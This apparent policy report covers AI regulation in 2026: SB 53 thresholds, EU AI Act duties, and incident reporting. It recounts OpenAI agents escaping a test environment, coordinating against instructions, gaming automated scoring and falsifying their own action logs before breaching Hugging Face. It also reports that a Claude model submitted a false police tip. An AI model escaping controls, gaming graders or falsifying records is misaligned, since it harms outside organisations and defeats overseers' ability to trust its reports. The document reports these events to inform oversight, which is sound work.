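A hypothetical model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's threshold of 10²⁶, but it is at eight times the level above which the European Union presumes a systemic risk, according to DLA Piper. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. If the developer uses another 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the model stays outside the law, but another 3 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

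*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous author's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that its low figures include this later training. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, still used more than 10²⁶ operations.

If Nesov is right, those models make Anthropic a frontier developer, so it must publish a framework. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier *models*. Anthropic would have neither duty for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, though the law encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models. A rival whose largest model also used 8 × 10²⁵ operations would not be a frontier developer, even if its model was just as good.

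Better training methods widen this gap each year. Nesov estimates that, with methods new in 2026, a given amount of computation achieves about as much as three times that amount did before. If that is right, the hypothetical model would be as capable as an older one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is well over the threshold, but the law would cover only the older model.

Legislators could use other triggers.

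| Trigger | Does it cover the model at 8 × 10²⁵? | When the company knows | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Before training | Hardly, since only the company has the figure |
| Revenue above $500 million | Only if the developer earned enough last year | At the end of each year | Yes for listed companies, less easily for others |
| A score on a test of dangerous capability | If it reaches the score | After training and testing | Yes, if they may run the test |

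A computation threshold has the great advantage of letting companies plan. A developer knows before spending the money whether the law will apply, and a university lab can be sure that it won't. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover the hypothetical model, but it would also cover many weaker ones, and the number of weaker models covered would grow as computing became cheaper.

A revenue threshold is simple, but it does not measure anything about the model. Used alone, it would cover a profitable company with a harmless translation program and miss a laboratory funded by investors. It also lags behind a company's growth. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028.

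A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger the law is meant to prevent. It would treat two equally dangerous models alike, regardless of how they were trained. But a developer cannot be sure of the result until the model exists. A developer that knows the test may also train the model to fail it, as in the federal review, and someone has to choose which dangers to test for.

Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, but a disclosure law that relied on it would miss the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at coding and science. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It generally falls as models become more capable, but two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs use loss, with other measurements,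 to set common limits on development. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A combination would work better than any single trigger. The state could require developers to run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests on every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and require the full transparency report only for models that reach a given score. The developer of the hypothetical model would have to test it, and the developer of a weak model of the same size would have to do nothing beyond the tests. For large developers, the law could also cover any model that performs about as well as one it already covers, so that a company could not avoid the requirements by training more efficiently.

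California has a procedure for updating the definitions, but it is slow. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether companies can determine early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Companies can easily tell early whether they meet the current threshold, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. The department stopped accepting public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed its figures.

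### Objections to regulating by disclosure

Critics complain that under SB 53 companies write the standard by which the state judges them. A reasonable defence is that developers know their models best, a test written into law could be obsolete in a year, and the state can enforce a commitment once a company has published it. Before SB 53, a large developer could ignore its own framework and face only criticism. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and enforce.

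But enforceability gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes that it will run 20 biological tests before every release, and another writes that it will assess biological risks "as appropriate". If both cut their testing in half to meet a launch date, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not, so the more specific commitment carries more legal risk. Public comparison of the frameworks may discourage vague commitments somewhat, though concern for reputation has so far produced only modest transparency.

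In November 2026, an expert group and a state agency recommended that the state set baseline standards and let companies add to them. They also proposed independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown proposal revives part of the idea behind the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

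Another objection is that disclosure may inform nobody who can act on it. A customer who reads that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons cannot stop other people from using it. The Office of Emergency Services may understand the danger but has no power under SB 53 to block the release. If the company described the risk truthfully and its own framework allowed the release, the attorney general has no case either. In Bovens's terms, the company has given an account, but no forum can impose consequences for releasing the model.

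Defenders can answer that legislators are the intended audience and did act. Within about a year of signing SB 53, Newsom had signed two more laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations would make independent oversight compulsory. This is evidence that better information can lead to stronger rules, but it is weaker evidence for SB 53, because the governor's office linked the new proposals to a series of models escaping their test environments, and the law had not required OpenAI to report the best-known case.

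Anthropic had proposed compulsory safety frameworks and system cards in 2025, but by June 2026 it too held that transparency was no longer enough. A leading developer may favour stricter rules partly because it can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. But a company has little to gain from exaggerating how weak its own regulation is, and Anthropic's conclusion fits the events of that summer, when labs were finding break-ins months after they had happened. Disclosure is still needed, because auditors need written commitments to audit against and regulators need to know what to inspect. The stronger proposals mostly add a check or a consequence to documents that SB 53 already requires.

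California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews two of them in *RTFB* (2026). He thinks AB 1, by the assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would clearly improve SB 53 and bring it closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 goes well beyond disclosure. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research and development, and could limit how fast capabilities advance.

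### Can Washington override the states?

The federal government has so far not overridden state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption), but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress has twice failed to pass a measure that would block state AI laws, according to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026).

After the failures in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, threatening to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne credits this pressure with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois. In March 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace state rules.

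Companies have a fair argument for a single standard. Complying with three sets of definitions and deadlines costs money without making a model any safer, and a company dealing with an incident should not have to spend the first days working out which form each state requires. The states' best answer is that they acted because Congress did not. If a federal law blocked their rules without setting comparable requirements, developers would again be offering only informal assurances.

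On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which is meant to satisfy both sides. Dunne describes it as a proposal to make the three states' approach federal. Its effect would depend largely on which state's law Congress copied and whether states could still go further. A federal copy of SB 53 that barred stricter state laws would end Illinois's audit requirement and fix the 10²⁶ threshold nationwide just as leading models are starting to fall below it.

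Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can already let companies follow a designated federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's, provided that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard does not have to require companies to send anything to California, so the state could end up knowing less about incidents than it does now.

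## European reports to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to tell a regulator far more than they tell the public. Most of the information goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It soon used that power to question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments.

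### What developers send, and when

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A developer can argue that its model exceeds the threshold without posing systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

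Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
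|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will | The model's place on a Commission list, subject to trade secrets |
| Safety framework, unredacted | Within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model report, unredacted | By the release date, then at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | A summary, on the same condition |
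| Incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Nothing |
| Technical documentation | On request | A summary of the training content |

The model report contains much more than California requires in a release report. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must supply all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection makes it harder to choose flattering examples. The company draws the sample itself, but the AI Office can ask for a larger one. The report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which few companies would share with competitors.

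Companies must also report whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision to go ahead with a model. European officials might therefore learn about requests that the US government has never published, such as the one to limit GPT-5.6. But companies may redact a model report where national security law requires it, so the US government could probably keep the most sensitive requests out of the reports.

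The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, with updates every four weeks. A final report analyzing the cause is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt, so it covers the kind of case that California's law missed.

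### Who signed the Code

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

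A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act if it sells its models in Europe, and it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects regulators to presume that signatories comply, which would give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act gives the formal presumption only to companies that follow an official European standard.

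### The Commission's powers

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

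The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the source code, the weights and everything the company's own employees can reach. They can also make the company switch off any logging of the officials' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions.

The Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens a formal case, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. The US government also acted fast when it restricted Claude in June, but European officials would have to tie their order to a breach of a published law. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined.

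### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July.

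The Commission's first formal step was broader. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

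OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

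On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that officials wanted to know whether the models had affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

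### Does the Act cover research?

The companies have a serious legal argument that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the two provisions together as limiting the Act to models on the EU market. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since researchers should be able to test an idea without first meeting the rules for a commercial product.

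The exclusion covers only testing before release, but Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 as well as an unreleased research model. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in Europe when it attacked a company's website, the exclusion does not apply to that incident, however broadly a court reads it. The Commission can ask for the dates of the test runs.

For unreleased models, the Commission would need a broader argument. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this argument, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release, as soon as a developer knows a model will meet the threshold. Signatories of the Code accept that they should manage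 risks throughout development.

These provisions may not be enough to make all the duties apply before a model's release. The Code is only a guide to complying with the Act and cannot extend it. "Development" in Article 55 could refer to further work on a model already on the market, and a duty to send one notice before release does not mean that all the other duties begin then too.

The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The exception does not clearly cover the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies meant to run simulations, even though a model that attacks a real website is acting in the real world.

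The Commission seems to have a good case over released models but a doubtful one over unreleased models. Timing is also a difficulty, because the companies disclosed the incidents before the Commission could fine anyone. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will not cover tests done when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

### Confidential or public?

The best argument for confidential reports is that companies can be more candid in them. A developer that publishes an account of its failure also gives it to competitors, attackers and anyone preparing to sue. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation offers some evidence that this approach works. Since the 1970s, American pilots have reported their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. But NASA also publishes many of these reports with identities removed, so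 that other pilots can learn from them.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents in confidence, but the office found them insufficient. The power to demand more information and to fine a company for misleading answers probably matters at least as much as confidentiality.

Confidentiality also protects trade secrets, such as the plans in a model report, and details that attackers could use. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act as a layered system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

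Companies can abuse this protection. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act's confidentiality article favours them, because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence while a regulator must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". Later rules partly address this objection. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces provisions that let the Commission require a company in a formal case to justify each claim of secrecy. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. It can also publish a secret when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. These rules apply to documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, so they have little effect on routine model reports.

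The usefulness of a confidential report also depends on how well the regulator can understand it. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to read model and incident reports, evaluate models, and follow up on questions to more than 30 companies. If they miss a weak test in a confidential report, few other people can notice it.

The European Commission recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Its members include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. People who understand frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them, and excluding them all would leave the AI Office with less expertise. The Commission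 publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts. When it appoints someone to evaluate a model, it must also consider that person's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, can also have political causes. The AI Office is not an independent agency, and it promotes European AI companies as well as enforcing the Act, so it could be more lenient with a European developer than with an American one. Pressure can also come from abroad, as when Trump threatened trade retaliation in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google in a competition case. If similar pressure led the Commission to settle quietly with an AI company, confidentiality would make it hard to discover why.

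As in the American review, secrecy is harder to justify for the basic facts of enforcement, such as whether a company filed its incident report on time or whether the AI Office rejected its explanation of why a model was safe. At present, outsiders have to take the company's word that it filed on time and may never hear about a rejection.

### Who checks the AI Office

Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Challenging the Commission for doing too little is much harder. EU courts normally hear an outsider's case only if a decision affects that person directly and individually. Few people could show this for a decision about a model report they have never seen.

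The European Parliament can question Virkkunen, and the European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of poor administration but cannot impose a remedy. EU residents can also request Commission documents, but the law, like FOIA in the United States, has exceptions, including ones for commercial interests and investigations. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to report to Parliament by August 2028, two years after the start of enforcement, on how well the AI Office is working. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission would be assessing part of itself.

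The AI Office must itself publish some information. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, though it may have to leave out trade secrets. Outsiders can use such a list to see which models the rules cover, which is hard to find out in California. The Scientific Panel's membership must also be public, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

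The Commission could add yearly figures on how many incident reports it received, how many were late, how many models it evaluated and how often it made a company change something. It could also name the companies it questions once they have replied. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech, so the public learned from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. If the Commission opens formal cases against them, it must issue a formal decision to close those cases without a penalty. If it published its reasons, outsiders would know whether the companies had complied, the evidence was too weak, or the research exemption had put their tests outside the Act.

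## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and how outsiders learned of it

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a test environment at OpenAI and compromised the systems of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. They also got into accounts on several other services. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public. Outsiders learned what happened from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's own statements, from investigators OpenAI invited, and from employees who talked to reporters.

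### What the public knew, and when

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public believed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission | Nobody outside knew | Everything |
| 27 June and 5 July | Alerts led staff to agents misusing, then taking over, an internal system | Nobody outside knew | Everything |
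| 11–13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face | Nobody outside the two companies knew | Everything |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach and said it had told law enforcement | An unknown attacker had used an AI agent | Whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the connection, and it told Hugging Face | The same | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | A test had gone wrong and OpenAI had caught it | The earlier alerts and the other services |
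| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | OpenAI had missed chances to act sooner | What executives had known |
| 29 September | The New York Times reported that executives had set aside warnings | Managers had put the release schedule first | The emails themselves |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested that it could have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model that had none. Both guesses implied that someone had launched the attack on purpose. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first driven by an AI agent.

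On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found its connection to the breach three days later, when Hugging Face confirmed that login credentials in the agents' files were ones it had already replaced. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its dealings with Hugging Face, other affected companies and outside experts, but does not mention notifying a government agency. OpenAI may have told officials privately.

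OpenAI made its public statement within about a day of finding the connection, and called its findings preliminary. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July, but did not mention the alerts of the previous weeks. It also called one of the two models "pre-release", which readers could easily take to mean OpenAI's next product. A week later, the company explained that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services.

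OpenAI disclosed the most in its August report. According to the report, agents in a separate project had used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack. On 27 June, the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took it offline, but cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The company acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its report focused on technical lessons and left the review of how staff had handled the signals to separate work.

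### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a fuller set.

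The investigation revealed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Some agents had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. Investigations of this kind rely mainly on such records, so a developer's logs may not be enough to establish what its models did.

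OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The report therefore gives strong evidence of what the agents did but almost none of how OpenAI's managers acted.

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except the broad terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

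METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had lied. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to let a competitor process its confidential records.

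METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement in drafting and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will feel this pressure much more than a public authority with legal powers would. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI. The attorney general could ask about the decisions that METR had agreed not to examine.

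### Anthropic's false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic announced that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

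On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police website, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve grieving families.

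OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the attack ended, while Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police about a false tip, a far less serious incident. This is partly because the attack was easier to notice. It set off alarms at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, whereas a false tip looks like any other tip until someone reads the model's transcript.

Anthropic had been searching its transcripts that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that looked for models escaping test environments or exploiting faulty ones. A narrow definition of an incident limits what a company searches for. Haiku was working on web pages that Anthropic had given it, so a search for escapes would probably have missed the tip.

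### What should count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) could not tell whether this category covered the attack on Hugging Face, partly because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

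On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days later. That evidence might not have changed the office's conclusion, since the law's threshold also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the office had announced its conclusion before the most relevant facts were public. The underlying mistake, which Arnold and Llerena identify, is that the law requires a company to establish the facts before it must file the report meant to provide them.

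They would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. This aim is sensible, but the test is vague and would be hard for an engineer to apply during an incident. A simpler rule would cover any case in which a model acts on someone else's system without permission or gets around a control that its developer set. Staff could apply it without estimating the damage or guessing at the model's intentions. Both the attack on Hugging Face and the false tip would qualify.

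Agents constantly make small mistakes, so under a broad rule a state office could receive thousands of reports and overlook the important one. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting burden to the event, with brief reports for a wide range of incidents and detailed ones for a few. A company could list minor incidents in a quarterly table and write full accounts only of serious ones. In either case, it should directly tell the people affected, because they may need to repair something.

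In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### When the clock should start

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If the law had covered this one, the due date would have depended heavily on what counted as discovery.

| OpenAI's "discovery" | Report due | Timing relative to the attack of 11–13 July |
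|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees agents reach the internet | 10 June | A month before |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to a test | 12 July | During |
| 5 July: responders find agents in control of an internal system | 20 July | A week after |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 4 August | Three weeks after |

Only disclosure on the first date would have given anyone outside the company time to intervene. But in May the staff had only seen agents break a rule, and they may have had no reason to expect an attack on a company.

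The August report says that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although another team had noticed some of it in May. If the deadline starts to run only when senior managers understand a problem, a company gains time by keeping them uninformed. It would be better to start it when any employee has the basic facts. The first notice could then be a few lines long, with a full report once engineers have contained the problem, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where fast reporting would get in the way.

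Legislators could also set a time limit for looking for incidents. For example, they could require developers to review within 30 days the transcripts of any test in which a model could reach the internet. Under that rule, Anthropic should have found the false tip by 17 August.

### Near misses

In the near misses of 27 June and 5 July, agents defeated OpenAI's controls but, as far as anyone knows, did not harm any outsiders. On 6 July, OpenAI followed normal cybersecurity practice by telling the software company JFrog about a flaw the agents had exploited in its product, which allowed JFrog to repair it. Other labs running similar tests would have benefited from knowing that agents had begun to cooperate against their instructions, but OpenAI did not publish this until after the attack.

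Near misses can also show which safeguards work. OpenAI calculated that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found faulty test environments that its models had made use of without compromising anything outside them, and it disclosed this although no state law required it to. A useful report of a near miss would state which control failed, how long the failure went unnoticed, and what stopped the problem from spreading.

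### How to avoid punishing candour

Companies that look hardest for incidents will tend to report the most, so they may look more dangerous than companies that keep no log. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, writes that OpenAI had the most incidents that staff had internally classed as concerning. Its models may behave worse, or its staff may record more incidents.

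Requiring every developer to run the same minimum search would make the numbers more comparable, particularly if each also published how many transcripts it searched. Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form. They note that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose information face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

Regulators could reserve the heaviest penalties for late, missing or false reports and be more lenient with companies that report promptly. Full immunity would go too far, because Hugging Face should still be able to recover its costs, and a company that ignored warnings should remain responsible even if it later reports the result honestly.

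### What insiders revealed

The New York Times report of 29 September covered some of what METR could not ask about. According to its opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no further security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them.

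The warning is well supported because the Times had seen messages. Whether heeding it would have prevented the attack is less certain, because the published passages do not specify what the employees wanted OpenAI to do.

Within days, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports conflicting explanations. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Korbak said the company had told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email,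 using access it had given her for recruiting.

Outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was justified, because OpenAI has not published specific reasons. An employee who mishandles secrets can deserve dismissal, even one who works on safety. But the three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and dismissals can have this effect whether or not they are justified.

### What whistleblower law covers

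SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
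| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let foreigners steal the technology |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, or colleagues who can investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or superiors |

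SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send a monthly update to the person who made the report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel, the directors should have heard about the weak monitoring within three months, regardless of what the executives thought of it.

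The protection against retaliation is less certain. Testing a model with too little monitoring may be dangerous, but it is not clearly illegal, and California's general whistleblower law covers only suspected violations of law. SB 53 also covers lawful conduct, but only if the employee reasonably believes it creates a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a high threshold of casualties or damage. An employee worried about a smaller break-in might not be protected, unless the poor monitoring also broke a promise in OpenAI's published safety framework. The federal bill has no such numerical threshold and would have suited this case better.

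Even so, OpenAI's executives already knew about the concern, so a protected report would have helped only by alerting someone outside the company. The attorney general, for example, could have asked questions in the spring rather than issuing a subpoena after the attack.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who go to a journalist, though that is how the public learned of the warnings. This limit has some justification, since a reporter cannot always judge which details would help an attacker. The omission of outside evaluators is harder to defend. If Korbak's account is correct, he lost his job over conversations with METR, which OpenAI itself had asked to investigate, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR. Legislators could protect disclosures to evaluators that the company has already agreed to work with.

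Classified work is largely outside California's reach. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and an engineer with a security clearance cannot legally hand classified records to a state attorney general. A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report serious dangers to an inspector general or Congress. An OpenAI engineer working at a combatant command would have to rely on that law, and the president could dismiss the inspector general who received the report.

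## Evaluators working inside the companies

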